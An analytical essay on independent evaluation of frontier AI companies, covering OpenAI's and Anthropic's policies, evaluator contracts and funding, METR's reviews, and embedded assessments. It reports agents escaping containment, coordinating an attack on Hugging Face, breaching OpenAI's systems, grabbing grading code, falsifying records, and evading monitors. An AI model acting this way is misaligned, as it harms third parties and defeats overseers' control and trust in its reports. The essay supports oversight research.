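In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California and EU law. Under this framework, the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts," which "may include" independent evaluators. The older policy required OpenAI to use an independent evaluator if it had decided that a model needed deeper testing and a good evaluator was available, but the newer one does not.

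Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the newer policy a watered-down version of the older one and says California can penalise OpenAI for failing to follow the newer one. The older policy, which makes the firmer promise of outside testing, therefore has less legal force behind it. OpenAI responds that the two policies work together and that the older one covers practices beyond what the law requires.

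In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would extend its *Preparedness Framework* and that it intended to involve external organisations. Not For Private Gain reported that, as of September, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025. For Astra, a model whose hacking abilities might reach OpenAI's highest danger level, the company promised tests by government agencies and by "select AI safety organizations" that it would choose itself.

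Other companies have kept similar discretion. Many of them signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, in which they agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate." *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), guidance from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" and describes developers as bringing in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals." It suggests a light check for models far from any danger threshold and a more thorough one for models near a threshold. That is sensible if somebody other than the developer can tell how near the model is to the threshold.

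Some flexibility is reasonable, because companies release many minor updates and a duty to have outsiders test each one would overwhelm the few evaluators there are. But a company could limit its duty to models that meet a condition outsiders can check, such as a certain amount of computing power used in training.

### Models that never launch

Most outside tests happen because a company is about to launch a model. If a company uses a model only internally, it has no upcoming launch as a reason to call an evaluator, even though its staff may use the model every day to write code and run experiments.

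A model can cause harm well before its launch. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, the software agents running on these models had been communicating on an improvised message board since May, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. An evaluator who arrived shortly before the public launch would have been too late to prevent the attack. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become more capable.

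OpenAI's policies only partly cover this period. The *Preparedness Framework* applies to significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones, but OpenAI still decides whether an outside test is warranted. The *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly covers released models. It covers internal models only "in some cases," for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

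The gap would matter much more if a company kept its strongest models for internal use only. Withholding a dangerous model from the public may well be right, but it would also remove the usual occasion for an outside test, which is currently a public release. Readers of system cards would still see evaluations of the weaker models.

CAISI's work on unreleased models shows that companies can choose to invite testers earlier. The announcement doesn't make clear whether those models were in internal use or only awaiting launch.

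### Other ways to set off a test

Under one 2024 proposal, once ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR, an outside evaluator, must be able to use it too. According to the proposal, companies might accept this voluntarily, and a law could replace METR with any auditor the government approves. Evaluators could also see a running log of who has access, with code names for unreleased models, so that a company couldn't give more people access without evaluators knowing.

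This rule's great advantage is that it would apply even to a model that never launches. But it is based on the number of people, and nine researchers could run thousands of copies of a model as agents. The Hugging Face incident grew out of about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. A rule based on the computing power spent on internal use would be harder to evade, but also harder for an outsider to check. Letting one evaluator log in also isn't the same as giving a team the time and technical help to run a proper evaluation.

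Under a fixed calendar, evaluators would examine a company's strongest model every few months, whether or not it had been released. METR's Frontier Risk Report already follows a calendar. A company couldn't avoid the examination by delaying or cancelling a launch, and evaluators could plan their staffing. But a model that entered internal use the day after one examination would go unexamined until the next. If examinations came every six months and new models arrived at random, the average wait would be three months. UK AISI has suggested testing whenever a model in training beats the previous best on general tests, and a company could combine that with a calendar to shorten the wait.

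A minimum testing window, such as the 20 business days in the two standards, would keep outside testers from being rushed. It would not cover internal models if it applied only before a launch. It would also need a rule about late changes, or a company could give testers an early version on time and replace it with a very different one on day 19.

Companies can object to a month's delay because a competitor may launch in the meantime. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model and only a short check on the final one, which could shorten the delay, but it says it is still an open question how similar the two models have to be. The objection is also weaker now that the executive order lets the government ask for 30 days with the most capable models.

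For internal models, testing on a fixed calendar seems the best of these options, because the schedule doesn't depend on anything the company does. For public launches, a minimum testing window is the more direct fix.

### What the companies say it would cost

The security risk is greater for some kinds of access than for others. RUSI, whose study Google supported, lists seven kinds of risk, including stolen login details and access that outlasts the test, and ranks them partly by how deep the access goes. Security is therefore a strong reason not to hand over a model's weights, but a much weaker reason to let an evaluator send questions for one week instead of four. A longer test leaves more time for a leak, which is why RUSI recommends access that expires.

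Companies also cite the engineering work that outside testing requires. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement, and Anthropic has said that working with METR took significant scientific and engineering support. Someone who knew that work explained that Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that run its models, which made it hard to keep a restricted model online, and that the contact people on both sides kept changing. This person thought that once a company has set up access for outsiders, sharing the next model takes very little work.

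That is probably too optimistic for the newest models. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI imposed its strictest security rules on all work involving Astra and paused many of its own experiments until they complied. Outsiders who want to run hacking tests on such a model need comparable protection. OpenAI has promised to give its testing partners recommended security controls.

Someone at one of the large developers reportedly replied, less diplomatically, that outside evaluators are slow and that the company is far better at drawing out what its own models can do. This may be true, and it's a good reason for the company to share its methods and internal results with evaluators, as UK AISI asks. The engineering objection is also weaker if tests follow a fixed calendar, because the company could do most of the set-up work once and schedule later tests for quiet periods. An evaluator who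 arrives a week before launch needs help from engineers when they are busiest.

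## What may evaluators publish, and who pays them?

An evaluator may find something worrying in a model and still need the company's permission to tell anyone. Outsiders rarely see the contracts that set these rules, but in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with the third parties that test its models before release. The assessors it signed up a year later have newer agreements.

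### OpenAI's contract terms

Under the first excerpt, an evaluator may use its results for research, teaching and academic papers on three conditions. The use can't be commercial, it can't reveal OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and OpenAI must approve the text in writing before the evaluator publishes or discloses anything. OpenAI says it checks these texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit it to those grounds or set a deadline for its answer.

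Under this clause, OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them are confidential. A model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it on the date the evaluator wants to publish, so some results could stop being confidential once a model launches. But the definition also covers individual versions and snapshots. Evaluators who work before a launch often test early versions, or versions without safeguards, that OpenAI never releases. On a literal reading, those results stay confidential even after the finished model is released.

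A second excerpt is broader. It covers any information about OpenAI's business, finances, products or research that the evaluator learns during the work, everything the evaluator produces, and the terms of the agreement. The evaluator may use this information only to do its work for OpenAI. The excerpt exempts information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator already had, or that it gets from someone else who is free to share it.

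The last excerpt is less restrictive. The duty of confidence ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which the evaluator must protect as long as they remain secret. Researchers can publish noncommercial findings about the version OpenAI has released to the public without its approval. They can also obey a law or court order that compels disclosure, although they have to try to limit what they reveal and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This excerpt uses different names for the parties, so it probably comes from a different contract, and an evaluator who signed the stricter one may have no two-year limit. Even two years is a long time in this field, given that OpenAI launched o1-preview, o3 and GPT-5 within twelve months.

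Suppose an evaluator finds that an early version of a model lies about its work in one task out of ten. Before the launch, the evaluator can't tell the public without OpenAI's written approval. After the launch, it can repeat the tests on the public version and, under the more generous excerpt, publish those results without approval. If that version lies just as often, the public learns about the problem only after the launch. If OpenAI has fixed the problem or cancelled the model, the evaluator needs approval to describe what it originally found, or has to wait two years and can then publish only if the finding doesn't count as a trade secret. If OpenAI refuses approval, the evaluator probably can't announce the refusal, because the refusal is also information about OpenAI that it learned through the work.

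OpenAI seems to have made little use of these powers, at least in the cases outsiders know about. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR redacted from its public report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances it had requested from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it gave OpenAI on August 1, 2025. According to Sato, none of this affected METR's conclusions. OpenAI also points to published reports by Apollo Research and by Irregular, another outside tester, but these can't show whether OpenAI has blocked other reports.

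In a survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed possible answers to the question of what outside evaluators may publish. These ranged from letting evaluators publish after the release without approval to keeping the findings inside the company. One option in between is for the company to give up its veto before it knows the findings, by promising to print the evaluator's own report, unredacted, in the document it publishes with the model.

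Evaluators also restrict themselves. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information, and gives each unreleased model a code name, such as "playful-panda". It warns that even confirming that it lacks access to something can reveal information by exclusion. These rules are sensible, since a company won't share a secret model with people who might reveal that it exists, but they also make it hard for METR's staff to tell the public when a company has denied them access.

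### The Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave up their veto in a pilot that examined the risk from AI agents the companies use internally. The pilot led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Each of the four companies let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Each also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report on all four. METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy a week before publication and made some small edits in response, but the companies had no right to approve the report.

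METR had plenty of evidence of its own. Its *Progress Report* (2026), an update for supporters, lists four METR benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. METR also drew on incidents that the companies reported privately.

The conclusion was uncomfortable for the companies. METR judged that their internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents couldn't yet make such a deployment very hard to shut down, but expected this to change within months. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July, suggests that METR hadn't exaggerated.

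METR also acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could withdraw without public disclosure, as long as it hadn't yet approved any non-public information for the report. Readers therefore know that four companies finished, but not how many started. The report didn't pass or fail companies, so an undisclosed withdrawal would have distorted its picture of the industry rather than a pass rate.

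The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR drew attention to a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It had a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. It gives the same reason for offering the silent exit.

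The relationships also affected the text. In some cases METR left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Any careful editor would cut such claims, but the rule is fair only if METR applied it equally to flattering ones.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier to get four competitors into the same report, but it also removed much of the pressure the report could have put on them. METR told its supporters that the companies' systems for monitoring agents varied in quality, and that people could disable or fool them. A customer or a regulator would want to know whose system was worst, and a company that knew it would come last would have had a reason to improve before METR arrived.

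METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite all this, and calls the pilot an excellent step toward a model that others can copy. It wants clearer standards in future assessments for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. METR's defence is convincing for the main conclusion, since a report written to please the companies is unlikely to have suggested that their agents could go rogue, but it is less reassuring about what METR chose not to ask or publish.

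### What a redaction summary tells the reader

The report comes with a one-sentence "redaction summary statement", in which METR says that no company redacted information important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

If readers trust METR, they can infer that no company secretly removed a fact that would have changed the outcome. This matters a lot because Milgrom's argument for assuming the worst when a company is silent depends on checks of this kind. METR can vouch for what happened to the information it received, but it can't establish that a company told it everything. A company that wants METR to state that nothing decisive was removed also has a reason not to redact such facts, because METR would have to tell readers.

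The statement doesn't reveal how much the companies removed, or which of them removed it. METR acknowledges that a number of "interesting pieces of color" supporting its key claims were removed without any note in the text. These details wouldn't have changed the conclusions, but they might have changed how seriously people took them, because an account of exactly what one agent did is much harder to forget than a statement that agents sometimes exceed their instructions.

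### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has had a different arrangement with Anthropic since 2025. Anthropic argues in a report that its models pose little risk. METR reads a private version of the report and publishes a review. When Anthropic has asked, METR has also judged the redactions in the public version.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first of these. It concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage work in ways that could later lead to a catastrophe. METR looked at how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redaction affected a point on which METR disagreed with the report. METR found the redactions small and justified. The only redactions that mattered to its assessment covered how much more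 computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep these details private, but persuaded the company to tell readers what kind of information METR had seen.

The review also caught a mistake. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. A model that learns to make its written reasoning look good may stop writing down what it is really doing. METR asked for details, and when Anthropic investigated, it found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised its report. Someone who had read only the public version probably wouldn't have known what to ask.

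METR still had to take a good deal on trust. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power. It got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched, but interviewed only one before it finished the review.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR pointed out that one of the four was only commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm, though it agreed that publishing all five wouldn't have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. Anthropic had also told METR things in private correspondence that weren't in the report in any form, and METR didn't review whether they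 should have been. A company can therefore avoid a check on its redactions by leaving awkward material out of the report from the start.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research and wasn't very close to doing so, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An answer from an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have counted as reassuring. Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question.

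METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR published one review of the original text and another that took the expected changes into account. METR (2026) recommended reading the first review, which shows what Anthropic had claimed before anyone checked it.

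Two more reviews cover Anthropic's report of August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was part of a deeper assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

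The same August report shows how the public and private versions of a text can differ without either being false. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

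Anthropic's power over these reviews has changed over time:

| Review | Anthropic's power over publication | How Anthropic used it |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Review under a non-disclosure agreement | No changes |
| METR, March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
| METR, May 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions, but small changes after feedback |
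| METR, November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | METR describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions |

Anthropic could stop publication of the March and May reviews, but it let METR tell people throughout that a review was under way. If a review had never appeared, METR's silence would at least have looked odd. The companies in the Frontier Risk Report couldn't stop its publication, but they could withdraw without the public knowing. It would be better if companies could do neither, and the November terms come closer to that.

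The table suggests that the veto did no harm, and the May review is decent evidence for this, since Anthropic allowed METR to publish it even though it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. But nobody outside METR knows whether its staff softened a draft because of the veto. METR also agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. That could be a sign of capture, or the models may have posed little risk, as public use of the earlier ones suggests. A review that found a high risk would be a far better test of the veto, but no such review is known.

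### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator with good publication terms can still hold back findings if it needs the company's money. OpenAI offers to compensate its assessors with direct payment, free use of its models or both. It says it does this because assessors need stable funding, and that payment never depends on the results.

Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay for the work. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a model based on older industries, in which clients pay a fair market price. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it refuses grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its evaluation. These rules stop a company from buying a particular result, but Apollo may still want the company to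 hire it again.

METR takes no payment from AI companies and is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to the August 2026 entry in METR's *Updates*. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. Beth Barnes of METR once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding. METR now accepts nothing from employees of frontier AI companies, or from anyone donating at their direction.

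But METR does accept a lot of free credits for running the companies' models, which it uses for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Barnes cited this free access as an example of METR's conflicting incentives, and she was right to, because long tests on AI agents would otherwise be expensive. METR could reduce this dependence by paying for publicly available models and accepting free access only to unreleased ones. It has $71 million in new commitments, so it can probably afford to do this.

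The table shows what each kind of funding does for an evaluator's independence.

| Funding | Dependence it removes | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Company fees | On donors and government budgets | On the company, for access and the next contract |
| Free credits | On cash from the company | On the company, for the means to run tests |
| Donations | On the company's fees | On the company for access, and on donors |
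| Government budget | On company fees and on donors | On the company for access if testing is voluntary, and on politicians |

Evaluators often combine several sources of funding. METR, for example, receives funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, which is itself a government tester, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

Donors also create pressures. In its *Progress Report*, METR told supporters that the Frontier Risk Report was the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date, and that deeper access had let it draw a conclusion without the caveats earlier projects needed. Those caveats were about the evidence, so this doesn't contradict what METR wrote about its editorial limits. But the update didn't mention the silent exit, and a donor who read only the update would have had a more favorable view of the pilot than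 someone who read the Frontier Risk Report's account of its own limits.

Even without paying METR anything, the companies also affect how much money it has to raise, because they influence what it pays its staff. Barnes has written that METR competes with the companies for the same researchers, and that the companies' soaring pay makes hiring harder.

In October 2026, Anthropic published its own test of independence, under which evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A large consulting firm such as Accenture, which Anthropic pays, could pass the financial part because one client is a small share of its business. METR passes that part more clearly, but any evaluator that specialises in unreleased models depends operationally on the few companies that have them.

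An evaluator that refuses fees can still have personal ties to the people who work at AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, partly because of ties that METR itself disclosed. Some of METR's staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

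Gyges is right that accountants face stricter rules, but the comparison is limited because there are many thousands of accountants and very few people who know how to test a frontier model. METR could move to another building fairly easily, but it would have much more trouble finding qualified staff who have no friends at the companies.

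## What did outsiders gain and lose by working inside AI companies?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports relied mostly on documents and answers the company sent. In 2026 evaluators also began working on AI companies' premises, an arrangement called embedded assessment. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already drawn on what METR calls a "recent embedded red-teaming exercise". In red-teaming, testers try to defeat a system's defences.

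Outside evaluators who work on a company's premises can read records that it would never send by email. But they often use the company's computers, and they need its permission for most of what they do. The best-documented case is OpenAI between July and December 2026.

### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29, 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outsiders arrived at OpenAI to study what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them on a contract with METR. They set out their findings and terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

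The original plan was for two days. In a private report, the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 to clear this up and run more experiments. In their second report, they noted that the data was still incomplete. OpenAI invited them back again on August 15 and 16 and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. METR published the final report on August 26.

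An evaluator who tests a model just before launch seldom has time to point out a gap in the evidence and wait for the company to fill it. OpenAI deserves some credit for filling such gaps twice during a crisis, but METR couldn't have required it to. If OpenAI had stopped after the first visit, any public report would have been based on much less data.

By the end, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning. Three people couldn't read all of this, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. METR took no fee, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 in free credits. OpenAI also let it run far more queries at once than a normal customer could.

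The public learned the scale of the incident from this work, including that about 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 attacked. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how OpenAI's test was scored, and less to steal the answers. Some joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An outsider who read only a summary of the agents' actions would have had little chance of noticing. This is a strong argument for giving evaluators the raw transcripts, even if they need automated help to read them.

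### What the dates left out

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. For that period, the investigators addressed seven agreed questions about what the agents did, how they worked together and why. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation of itself and its plans for preventing another attack.

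The end date limited what METR's report covered. On July 19, six days after the period closed, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026). METR's report mentions this compromise but doesn't explain how it happened or how OpenAI responded.

The start date of the period METR was allowed to examine may also have mattered. In questions to OpenAI in September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had looked into the hijacking of a German website. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about the hijacking by June and took steps to cut off access. If so, OpenAI may have had a warning before that period began.

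The senator also asked whether METR and Redwood had unrestricted access to the logs for the whole incident. METR's report partly answers this. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later, and the data missed some of the relevant activity. METR considered the missing fraction small, but it was relying on data that OpenAI had collected.

There were decent reasons for a narrow scope. OpenAI was still investigating, the incident was very complicated, and three people with six days on site couldn't have examined everything. But the limits meant that METR could explain what the agents did without being able to judge OpenAI's own conduct, which is the more embarrassing subject for the company. OpenAI addressed its conduct in its own report, which METR didn't see before publication and didn't check.

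### What OpenAI could change in the text

The investigators' terms were better than those in OpenAI's 2025 contracts, under which an evaluator needed written approval to publish. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work. It could redact any other non-public information, and the two sides tried to agree on wording to show readers where it had done so. METR's summary statement says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

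METR's private report quoted more than a hundred excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and marked where it had done so. It also marked places where it wasn't sure what the original meant, which readers can't tell from a paraphrase.

OpenAI has an interest in keeping its models' reasoning private, since competitors could study it for clues about training or train their own models on it. But a cap of thirty excerpts is an odd way to protect that interest. Whether an excerpt gives something away depends on what it contains, and even a hundred short excerpts are far too few to train a model on. Reviewing each excerpt would have protected the same interest while withholding less from readers.

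OpenAI also commented on more than confidential facts, and in response METR made corrections and edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Some of these edits probably improved the report, because OpenAI's staff knew the systems better than anyone. But the summary statement covers only missing information, so readers can't learn from it whether an alarming paragraph was moved further down.

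METR says in a footnote that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. But it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

Overseers rarely admit this in the report itself. The pressure is the same as in the earlier worked example, but METR was concerned about more than its own next invitation. If companies stopped inviting evaluators altogether, the public would lose too. An evaluator can therefore soften a report for the public's sake, and readers will find that no easier to detect than softening out of self-interest.

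METR thinks the investigation set "an excellent precedent". It argues that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable, and that OpenAI was forthcoming with answers and data. The argument is persuasive when the alternative is no outside investigation. Without METR's report, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what its agents did.

But the terms are also part of the precedent. The next company to have a serious incident can offer the same deal, choosing the dates and leaving its own conduct out of scope, and point out that METR called the arrangement excellent. It would have been safer for METR to praise the access and speed but say plainly that nobody should copy the scope.

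### The promise of September

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. By then, the Hugging Face attack had made the case for such access much easier to understand.

Apollo Research made that case in detail later in the month. It described the limits of testing only a finished model and pointed out that the danger depended on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors covered every place where agents ran. An evaluator can't learn that by sending questions to a model. Apollo's remaining worry was evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Records of a model's ordinary work inside the company can help, because nobody set that work up as a test.

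*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that companies offer continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a dispute. It recommends covering at least three areas: how the company monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned, which roughly means that they pursue the goals their developers intended.

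OpenAI published its own ideas the next day. They consisted of four areas and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI also said that outsiders would be able to assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

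Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the companies' commitments but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if their findings carried little weight in real decisions. Apollo wanted to be one of these evaluators, so it had a commercial reason to ask for more access, resources and influence, and it would soon find out whether its warning was justified.

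### Three dismissals

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. Both accounts appear in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three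 also wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement over safety, and they later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

Outsiders can't easily check either account, and both could be partly true. A contact whose job is to help an evaluator understand an incident will sometimes have to decide on the spot whether a detail is safe to share. If the company's general policy on sensitive information is stricter than the job requires, the contact can do the job well and still break the policy.

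An evaluator needs such a person because a company can answer a request fully and truthfully while leaving out facts the evaluator has no reason to ask about. In an invented example, an evaluator asks for every alert that a company's monitoring system raised in June, and the company sends them all. An engineer who knows the system could add that the monitor had been switched off on one group of machines for ten days that month.

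The engineer runs the same kind of risk as an evaluator who writes a candid report, but with a salary, unvested shares and a career in a small industry at stake. After October 9, anyone at OpenAI in that position had a new reason to answer only the question they were asked. This would be true even if OpenAI was entirely right about the three researchers, because their colleagues couldn't know exactly what had been allowed.

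A company can't let employees tell outsiders whatever they like. Some information would help a competitor or a hacker, and the company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks it. But it could agree in advance with the evaluator on what the evaluator's contact at the company may discuss, promise in writing not to punish honest answers within those limits, and have someone other than the contact's manager settle doubtful cases.

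### The November pilots

On November 16, five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations. It presented the agreements as fulfilling OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main access |
|---|---|---|
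| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and versions saved during training, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings, using Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
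| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating by models | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model), has a different role from the others. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That may be very useful for safety, but a company doesn't submit to oversight by hiring a specialist to help debug its training.

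METR had the most freedom to choose what to investigate. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, which can also teach it to cheat. OpenAI chose to give METR access to its largest reinforcement learning run to date, and METR can decide what to look for in it, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Examining the largest run is also better than examining one OpenAI selects, because OpenAI can't pick the cleanest one, though outsiders still have to trust OpenAI about which run was the largest. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

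Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to embed six people for four months to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that if a model did reason about it, someone could detect that reasoning.

The last claim supports the middle two. If a model can hide its reasoning, finding no subversion in tests or in daily use is weak evidence that there was none. Apollo therefore needs to know how well OpenAI can detect hidden reasoning before it can conclude much from OpenAI finding no subversion. Detection may also get harder. According to Senator Blumenthal's questions, OpenAI has acknowledged that its Astra model will be harder to monitor and more prone to try to evade monitoring.

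None of the four pilots focuses on the security controls and permissions of internal agents, one of the three areas that GovAI recommended. This gap is surprising because the Hugging Face attack began with agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

### Working by OpenAI's rules

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of daily working conditions. Transluce's staff would have six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI provides the devices, workspace and computing power, and Transluce can use some of its own tools. Transluce and its staff take no payment.

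When evaluators work on the company's equipment, a model's weights and other secrets can stay inside the company's own defences, so OpenAI can show evaluators much more than it could safely send them. This removes one of the better arguments for giving evaluators only shallow access. But the evaluators lose some privacy, because a company that runs the computers could in principle see what they search for and prepare its answers.

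OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are fair grounds for rejecting someone, and naming them is better than leaving OpenAI free to reject anyone. But an evaluator may still hesitate to propose its most abrasive investigator.

Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This is one of the best terms in the programme, because a company that refuses an awkward request has to expect the refusal to become public. Under the 2025 contracts, an evaluator probably couldn't have announced a refusal.

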